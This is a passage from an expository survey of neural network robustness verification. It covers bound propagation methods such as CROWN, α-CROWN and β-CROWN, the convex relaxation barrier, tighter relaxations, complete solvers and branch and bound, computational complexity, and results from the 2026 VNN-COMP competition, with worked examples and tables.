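Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. The next table shows the average ℓ∞ distance that three methods certified on 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the attacker's target. Fast-Lin uses the same slope for the upper and lower lines, and Fast-Lip bounds the Lipschitz constant near the input.

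| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.00997 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 |

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs. Choosing the lower slope separately for each unit increased the certified distance by 21% on the first network and 26% on the second.

### Optimising the slopes

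Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best ones. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient descent, in a method now known as α-CROWN. Each step computes the bound, adjusts the slopes to tighten it, and moves any slope outside the range back to 0 or 1. The verifier can stop after any step and still have a sound bound.

Optimizing the slopes of the lower lines tightens the upper bound on the example's margin. Since u = |l|, CROWN sets both slopes to 1 and gets f(x) ≤ 2.5 − 2·x1, which can be as high as 4.5. Gradient descent moves both slopes to 0 and gives 2.5, the true maximum. However, a certificate needs the lower bound, which is −0.5 whatever the slopes because it does not depend on the lower lines.

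A linear program that uses all three sides of every triangle does no better. The top edges give r1 + r2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3, so the program's minimum cannot be below −0.5. The point x = (1, 0) with r1 = r2 = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and attains that value, although the actual ReLUs both output 1 at that x.

The two methods agree because the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program. With the same l and u for every unit, the best slopes give exactly the program's optimum. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can still give tighter bounds than a linear program in practice. The program treats l and u as fixed, while the gradient steps can also improve the slopes used to compute them, which shrinks the triangles in later layers. This does not help in the example, because the first layer's bounds are already exact.

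α-CROWN is also faster. Xu and colleagues estimate that it takes between a tenth and a hundredth of the time of a linear program, because it runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, reject exact linear programming for the same reason. Their verifier processes thousands of subproblems in parallel on a GPU, while linear-programming solvers typically run on ordinary processors.

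### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that a family of verifiers shares a limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. The family contains every method that replaces each activation function separately with convex constraints, using only a lower bound l and an upper bound u on that function's input. For a ReLU network, the best such method is the linear program over triangles, with l and u themselves computed by linear programs. No method in the family can certify a decision that this program cannot.

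Intervals, CROWN and DeepPoly all belong to the family of layer-by-layer relaxations. The later α-CROWN does too, because its improved values of l and u still come from lines around single units. Salman and colleagues also considered methods that start from the Lagrangian dual of the exact, non-convex problem. The best bound from these methods equals the bound from the best layer-by-layer relaxation. The barrier does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, Lipschitz bounds, exact solvers, or relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the affine layer before it.

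To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues ran the optimal program on trained networks. It requires solving two linear programs for each hidden neuron and image, and the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. PGD gives a lower bound on the share of test images with errors. The exact solver had an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it ran out of time. The last two columns are upper bounds from the optimal program and from a fast method in the same family.

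| Training and ε | PGD | Exact solver | Optimal program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For tight linear bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the third row, the optimal program failed to certify at least 27% of the test images even though the exact solver had proved them robust. Replacing the fast method with the optimal program raised the certified share by only about ten percentage points. The results in the last row are much closer because that network's training rewarded tight linear bounds.

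A second experiment measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example for ten images from each dataset. The distances PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances on MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD-based training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. Some of this gap may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples, but the comparison with the exact solver shows that a good part of it comes from the relaxation.

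### Where the looseness comes from

A ReLU's output equals z/2 + |z|/2, so the example's margin is 2.5 − x1 − (|z1| + |z2|)/2. The upper line z/2 + 1 replaces |z|/2 with 1, its largest value when z lies between −2 and 2. This bound is exact for one unit, but two units would reach it only if z1 and z2 were at the ends of their ranges together, which never happens. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and the verifier encloses this diamond in a square of twice the area.

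Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish geometric loss from functional loss. Geometric loss is the error from enclosing the true set in a simpler one, and functional loss is the error from using poor bounding lines over the chosen set. α-CROWN has no functional loss, since its best lines give the exact minimum over the box. Its geometric loss can be large, especially for Euclidean perturbations, because the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

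Every unstable neuron can add to the error. The top edge of its triangle is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the difference is −lu/(u − l), so the width of the input range alone doesn't determine the error. Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose input runs from −2 to 18 with one whose input runs from −4 to 4. By this formula, the largest error is 1.8 for the wide range and 2 for the narrow one. A neuron's effect on the final bound also depends on its coefficient in the margin. As ε grows, the triangles of unstable neurons get larger and more neurons become unstable, so the bounds can loosen quickly.

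Depth makes this worse because each layer's triangles depend on bounds from earlier layers. Suppose the example's f(x) were the input to a ReLU in a second hidden layer. Its true range is 0.5 to 2.5, so that unit is always on and needs no relaxation. However, the best range from linear relaxation is −0.5 to 2.5, so the verifier treats the unit as unstable and draws a triangle. When f(x) is 0.5, the relaxed unit may then output as much as 0.83 instead of 0.5, or as much as 1.25 with interval bounds, which start at −1.5. This error carries into the next layer's bounds, which add their own. Complete verifiers remove a triangle by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

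### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to constraints that relate a unit's output only to its own input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but gets past the barrier by relating the output to the separate inputs that make up z. In the example, r1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 ≤ 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, r2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives r1 + r2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the verifier adds only those it needs.

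Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several outputs together. On the diamond, (|z1| + |z2|)/2 is at most 1, which gives the joint constraint r1 + r2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1. This also yields the exact minimum of 0.5. The difficulty is the number of possible constraints. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) considers combinations in which each neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1. A group of two neurons needs 4 constraints, a group of three needs 20 and a group of four needs 72.

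Shmuel and Katz therefore add joint constraints only for two or three neurons that a heuristic selects. They tested this on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, using a complete verifier that started from one of three sets of bounds. The time limit was just under four hours per question.

| Starting bounds | Questions solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
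| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The fullest set of constraints gives the tightest bounds but solved the fewest questions, because computing the constraints took so much of the time. On easy questions, plain DeepPoly was usually the fastest.

Semidefinite relaxations capture the interaction between neurons with quadratic constraints. For a unit with input z and output r, the constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r² = rz describe the ReLU exactly. Maleki and colleagues explain how to make the problem convex. The verifier collects all products of pairs from the list 1, x, r into a matrix P and treats the entries of P as variables. A matrix that comes from an actual input has rank one. The relaxation drops this requirement and keeps only the condition that P is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues).

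For the example, the result can be worked out by hand. Adding the equations r² = rz for both units and completing the squares gives

(r1 − z1/2)² + (r2 − z2/2)² = (z1² + z2²)/4 = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ 1.

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2. So r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + √2, and the margin is at least 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.09. This bound certifies the decision but is not exact. The relaxation encloses the diamond in a disc instead of a square.

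| Shape enclosing (z1, z2) | Bound on r1 + r2 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Square (single-neuron triangles) | x1 + 2 | −0.5 |
| Disc (semidefinite relaxation) | x1 + 1.41 | 0.09 |
| Diamond (joint constraint) | x1 + 1 | 0.5 |

Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can give tighter bounds than a semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one neuron, though a verifier can combine both sets of constraints. The main obstacle to using semidefinite relaxations is computation. According to Chiu and colleagues, semidefinite programs are impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles millions.

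Recent methods keep part of the semidefinite relaxation. Maleki and colleagues include only selected products and check 2 × 2 blocks of P instead of the whole matrix. Their bounds lie between those of the linear and semidefinite programs, and they report running times orders of magnitude shorter than the semidefinite program's. They also apply the slower methods only to the wrong classes that faster ones cannot rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this approach matched the certified accuracy of the semidefinite program and cut the average time by up to 86%.

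*SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds a constraint of this kind to bound propagation for Euclidean perturbations, and runs on networks with 65,000 neurons. It encloses each layer's possible inputs in an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. This works well for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, but other networks can tilt and flatten the true set of inputs so that an aligned ellipsoid fits badly. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape, and report verified accuracy 17% to 57.5% higher than earlier methods on five networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation.

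Bound propagation would not be exact even with unlimited computation on joint constraints. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies a relaxation that uses the tightest possible convex constraints on each whole layer. It gives a small network whose first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint, so the relaxation includes it. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| from the first layer's output (u1, u2). This is 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum over the outputs that can occur is 1.

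Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and that treating any fixed number of layers together does not prevent this. Multi-neuron relaxations still have an advantage over triangle relaxations, because every continuous piecewise-linear function has some ReLU network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Triangle bounds are not exact for any network that computes the maximum of two inputs. Converting a given network into a form that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly takes a polynomial number of extra ReLU units. The alternative is to divide the perturbation set into convex pieces and bound the margin on each piece separately.

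## Complete verification by solvers and branch and bound

A verifier can divide the perturbation set by fixing unstable neurons on or off, which adds the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 respectively. The ReLU of a fixed neuron is linear, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the margin over any one wrong class is an affine function on a polytope, and a linear program finds its exact minimum. A verifier that accounts for every on/off pattern is therefore complete.

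Complete verifiers try to settle many activation patterns at once by bounding the margin while some neurons are still unfixed.

### Mixed-integer programs

A general-purpose solver can handle the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program. For each unstable neuron, whose input lies between l and u, the program has a 0/1 variable a and four constraints:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u·a
- r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

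If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. Stable neurons need no 0/1 variable. Tjeng and colleagues used this kind of encoding to compute the exact MNIST error rates given in the first section.

The solver starts by letting a take fractional values. The last two constraints then allow the largest r when a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives the top edge of the triangle. The solver's first bound is therefore the triangle bound, which is −0.5 in the running example, reached at x = (1, 0) with a = 0.75 for both units. The solver tightens this bound by setting a to 0 or 1 for one unit at a time.

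The solver's speed depends on l and u. If the bounds on z1 and z2 were only −4 and 4, the top edges would rise to z/2 + 2 and the solver's first bound would drop to −2.5. Computing tight ranges beforehand also leaves fewer neurons unstable. Even so, Li and colleagues note that mixed-integer solvers often struggle with large networks.

### Reluplex and conflict clauses

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier built specifically for ReLU networks. It belongs to a family of methods called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which decide formulas that mix logic with arithmetic. Reluplex searches for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, and treats the input z and output r of each ReLU as separate variables:

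1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the requirement that r = max(0, z).
2. If a neuron breaks that requirement, change its z or r, then restore any linear constraint that the change broke.
3. If the same neuron keeps needing repairs, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.

In the example, a counterexample needs r1 + r2 ≥ 2.5. The search might start at x = (1, 0) with r1 = r2 = 1.5, although both units should output 1 there. Lowering r1 to 1 leaves a sum of exactly 2.5, but lowering r2 as well gives 2, so the search has to raise one of them again. These repairs can never succeed because the true sum is at most 2. Reluplex eventually splits a neuron to prove this. In larger networks, many neurons never need a split.

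Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also reuses its proofs that a case contains no counterexample. It records the case's combination of on/off choices as a conflict clause and can skip any later case that includes that combination. A clause with fewer choices rules out more cases. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, describe how Marabou finds short clauses with a method called PICID. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.5. The clause can leave out any choice whose constraints have zero weight in that sum, because the contradiction holds without them.

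Suppose the search fixes the second neuron as on and then the first as off. The margin is now 2.5 − r2. Since r2 is at most 2 whatever the state of the second neuron, no counterexample exists with the first neuron off. The clause only needs to record that the first neuron cannot be off, which rules out two of the four patterns.

SAT solvers, which decide purely logical problems such as 3-SAT, have long used conflict-driven clause learning. NeuralSAT, another complete verifier, combines this technique with bound propagation.

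### Branch and bound

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, with bound propagation for the individual cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the basic algorithm:

1. Start a list that contains only the original problem.
2. Take a problem from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin with an incomplete verifier. If the bound is positive, the problem is settled.
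3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and add two subproblems to the list, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Return to step 2 until the list is empty, which proves that the decision is robust.

The search can also end with a counterexample. Li and colleagues take the point x* where the linear lower bound is smallest and compute the network's real margin there. If that margin is zero or negative, x* is a counterexample. Otherwise, x* is spurious, a product of the relaxation, and the search continues. Many verifiers also run an attack such as PGD before they start splitting.

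The next table applies the algorithm to the running example. It splits the first neuron and then, where necessary, the second.

| Case | Linear lower bound | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| First off | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 |
| First on | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| First on, second off | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

With the first neuron off, the bound is positive even though the second neuron is still relaxed to a triangle. The top edge of that triangle is exact at z2 = 2, where the minimum lies. With the first neuron on, the search must also split the second neuron. It ends with three leaves, rather than one for each of the four activation patterns, and each leaf has a bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum.

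A verifier can also split the perturbation set, for example by halving the range of one input. Li and colleagues consider this effective for networks with few inputs but intractable for images, which have too many pixels.

### Split constraints as multipliers

The minima in the table are over the whole square, although each case covers only part of it. This makes no difference here, because every minimum in the three leaves occurs at a point inside its leaf. In general, the minimum may lie at an input that contradicts the split. The bound might then stay negative after every neuron is fixed, even for a robust decision, so a verifier that ignored the split constraints would not be complete.

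β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds the constraints to the bound through Lagrange multipliers. For each split neuron it chooses a number β ≥ 0. If the neuron is on, it adds −β·z to the linear lower bound, and if the neuron is off, it adds +β·z. Inside the case this term is never positive, so the bound remains valid. Outside the case the term is positive whenever β is, which raises the bound at the points that should not count. The verifier can still minimise over the whole box, which takes one simple formula and no linear-programming solver.

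The upper bound on the example's margin shows the effect, with the signs reversed. When the first neuron is on and the lower line of the second has slope 0, the bound is f(x) ≤ 2.5 − x1 − x2. Its maximum over the square is 4.5, at (−1, −1), where the first neuron is off. Adding β(x1 + x2) with β = 1 gives f(x) ≤ 2.5, which is the true maximum for this case. In deeper networks, the verifier needs upper bounds of this kind for the hidden units.

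The verifier adds each term when the backward pass reaches the neuron's layer, and improves the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Once it has fixed every neuron, the best multipliers give the same minimum as the linear program, by duality, so the method is complete. The tool α,β-CROWN runs these computations on a GPU for many subproblems at once.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. Davis and Wu give the form that α,β-CROWN derives from settled cases, known as BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists when the neurons in a set P are on and those in a set Q are off. The cut is

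(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where a is the on/off variable from the mixed-integer encoding and |P| is the number of neurons in P. The only 0/1 values that break this inequality are those of the settled case. Unlike a conflict clause, the cut also restricts fractional values, so it can tighten bounds in cases where the verifier has not yet split those neurons.

In the example, suppose the verifier first verifies the case where both neurons are on. The cut is then a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The encoding already requires r1 ≤ 2·a1 and r2 ≤ 2·a2, so r1 + r2 is at most 2 and the margin is at least 0.5. The cut therefore proves all the remaining cases together. It also excludes the point that gave the solver its first bound of −0.5, where a1 + a2 was 1.5.

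### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a box is NP-complete. It is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern, a linear program can confirm the counterexample in polynomial time. The opposite question, whether the decision is robust, is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the running example. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

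A polynomial-time complete verifier would therefore prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. Lance Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

Proving that a problem is NP-complete does not establish how much more than polynomial time it needs. For a specific lower bound, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the hypothesis by giving an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a machine-checked proof. OpenAI also published a similar result that month, October 2026.

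Some lower bounds for verification depended on ETH. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers whether a network with d inputs and ℓ layers can produce a positive output. Its algorithm takes N^((ℓ−1)d + O(1)) time, where N is the length of the problem in bits, which is polynomial for a fixed depth and number of inputs. Assuming ETH, the paper also proved that no algorithm could have an exponent of N that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². ETH has since been refuted, so that proof no longer establishes the lower bound. The bound could still be true, because a false assumption does not make its consequences false, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

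The new algorithms do not make verification faster. They apply to 3-SAT and its close relatives, and Fortnow explains that they give no new results for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating those into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification involves arithmetic on real numbers, so translating it would probably add too many variables as well. The method is also impractical for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

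### Choosing which neuron to split

Progress on real networks comes from searching fewer cases, and the number of cases depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits. If a split near the top of the tree does not help, the verifier does much the same work twice. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates the benefit of each split from bounds the verifier has already computed. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, shortlists neurons with BaBSR, tries splitting each one and compares the resulting bounds.

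Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. Because this is slow, they do it only for the first five levels or rounds of the search, with 10 candidate neurons in Marabou and 15 in α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, a split that makes p other neurons stable in one case and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). This favours balanced splits, since a split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8.

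In Marabou, with BaBSR as the basic rule, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark of activation-pattern properties. This 57% increase is the largest in the paper, but it depends heavily on the depth setting. With a depth of 4 or 6 instead of 5, lookahead solved only 36 problems. On the MNIST networks, it solved between three fewer and eleven more problems than the basic rule alone. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved only two more problems across six networks, but it cut the average time by 15% to 24% on properties that needed branching to prove.

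Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample x* to choose which neuron to split. For each unstable neuron, they multiply the height of the triangle's top edge above the true ReLU output at x* by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. They then split the neuron with the largest product. They ignore errors from lower lines because the verifier can already reduce those by adjusting the slopes. In the running example, the first bound is 0.5 − x1. Every point with x1 = 1 minimises it, and their formula picks x* = (1, −1). At x*, the top edge is 1 too high for the first neuron, where z1 = 0, and exact for the second, where z2 = 2. The rule therefore splits the first neuron, as in the table above.

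The next table gives the average number of branches and the average time per problem in α,β-CROWN.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

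A few hard problems dominate these averages. On the Wide network, the new rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of problems, but its average branch count was over 50% higher. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest average time on three. The new rule needs no trial splits, which helped most clearly on the Deep network.

The coefficients have to come from the relaxation. When Li and colleagues used the gradient of the real network at x* instead, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to more than 300,000. A neuron that is off at x* has zero gradient, so the rule skips it even if its triangle relaxation is why the proof failed.

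### Lemmas from trial splits

Conflict clauses come from cases the search has already settled, but Davis and Wu look for similar facts before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, and runs one quick round of bound propagation each time. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, any counterexample must have the neuron in the opposite state. If they force a second neuron into one state, the method records an implication, such as "if neuron 3 is on, neuron 7 is off". A SAT solver combines these facts during the search. It can discard cases without computing any bounds, and it shortens conflict clauses by removing choices that follow from others.

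In the running example, the trial with the first neuron off gives a margin of at least 0.5, so any counterexample must have that neuron on. The same is true of the second neuron. Only the case with both on remains, and its bound is 0.5.

The table shows Marabou's results with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. ACAS Xu is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and SafeNLP contains networks that process language.

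| Benchmark | Proofs without lemmas | Proofs with lemmas | Counterexamples without | Counterexamples with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

Both versions already learned conflict clauses, so the increase in proofs comes from the new method. Lemmas help less with counterexamples, because finding one only requires reaching the right case, and a different search order can delay that. The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, with one to four more proofs on each of four benchmarks. On one of them, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

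The two lookahead papers differ on whether such lemmas are sound in α,β-CROWN. Davis and colleagues left them out, calling them unsound with α-CROWN because its bounds can become looser after a split. Davis and Wu derived them from α-CROWN bounds and proved them sound. Their argument looks right because a looser bound is still valid, so the verifier may miss some lemmas but will not derive a false one.

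### Reusing conflicts between problems

Verifiers often solve a series of similar problems. For example, a binary search for the largest ε at which a decision is robust tries one value after another. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save the conflict clauses from each run, which record on/off combinations that contain no counterexample. A combination with no counterexample in one perturbation set has none in any smaller set inside it, but may have one in a larger set. Each run therefore reuses clauses only from runs with a larger ε.

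If the running example had 1.9 in place of 2.5, the search at ε = 1 would find a counterexample. It might also rule out any counterexample with both neurons off, where the margin is 1.9. The next run, at a smaller ε, could then skip that combination.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and searched for the robust radius of 1,000 MNIST images. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images whose radius was found within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The gain was larger in a spacecraft-docking task where the verifier repeatedly halved the set of inputs, since every clause from the whole set also applies to each half. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. Reuse made little difference in a third task, finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a decision, where the final sets had 844 pixels on average instead of 849.

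### Skipping levels of the tree

Ren and colleagues reduce the number of bound computations instead of the number of splits. Along any path down the search tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes it at every level. Their tool, BMiner, fixes several neurons at once and jumps to the level where it predicts the bound will reach zero. If the bound is −0.6 at the root and −0.4 after two splits, a straight line reaches zero after six, so BMiner tries level six next. A binary search then finds the exact level where the bound turns positive. BMiner must still resolve the opposite choice at each level down to that point, so skipping levels leaves no input unchecked.

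The bound can fall after a split because α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes separately for each case. On four of the five networks tested, at least 97% of paths had no such fall, but on the fifth, a four-layer MNIST network, the figure was 72%. These falls affect speed but not soundness, since BMiner accepts a case only when its bound is positive.

On 500 problems, BMiner's average time was 17% to 29% below that of α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, because it jumped too far and had to go back. A simpler version, which doubles the size of each jump without using the bounds to estimate the distance, reduced the time by only about 4%. Ren and colleagues ran the comparison on an eight-core cloud machine. The reduction could be different on a GPU, where α,β-CROWN can compute the bounds of many cases in parallel.

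## What current verifiers can solve and how far to trust them

Researchers usually choose their own networks, time limits and hardware when they test a verifier, which makes results hard to compare across papers. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run tools on the same problems since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

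### The 2026 competition

Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Teams choose their tools' settings, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score proportionally, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, for a maximum score of 2,400.

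| Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
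| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, solved 94% of the instances. It lost only 56 points, almost all on two benchmarks. On one of them, SoundnessBench, it solved 59 of 60 instances, but a single wrong answer cut its total from 590 points to 440. Vibecheck earned 530 there with 53 correct answers and no mistakes.

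The tools rank differently by number of instances solved than by score. For example, Bright solved more instances than NNV but entered 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered 19. The totals of solved instances also depend heavily on SafeNLP, which supplies 1,080 instances, all on text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck also took the first two places in a smaller extended track of six benchmarks, one of which compares two networks.

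Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimisation, integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It matched α,β-CROWN's score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks and beat it on two. Both developers also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh, so the result shows what an agent can do under expert direction and is weaker evidence of what one would build for a newcomer to the field.

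### How much the elaborate methods add

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a simple baseline. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It solved 46% of the instances.

The more elaborate tools gain most of their advantage on proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The SafeNLP benchmark also raises SuperSimple's overall result, because it supplied more than half of the instances SuperSimple solved. On the other 23 benchmarks together, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

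The difference between tools varies widely by benchmark. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances, so that benchmark is no longer much use for comparing tools. On LinearizeNN, which concerns an aircraft taxiing controller, it solved 15 of 60, while nine other tools solved all 60.

Branching explains only part of this difference. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, unlike the leading tools. Some image benchmarks also excluded every instance that CROWN could verify, which ruled out most of the proofs SuperSimple could have found.

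### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The next table covers five benchmarks of very different sizes. Residual networks have shortcut connections that add a layer's input to its output. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | vibecheck solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
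| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

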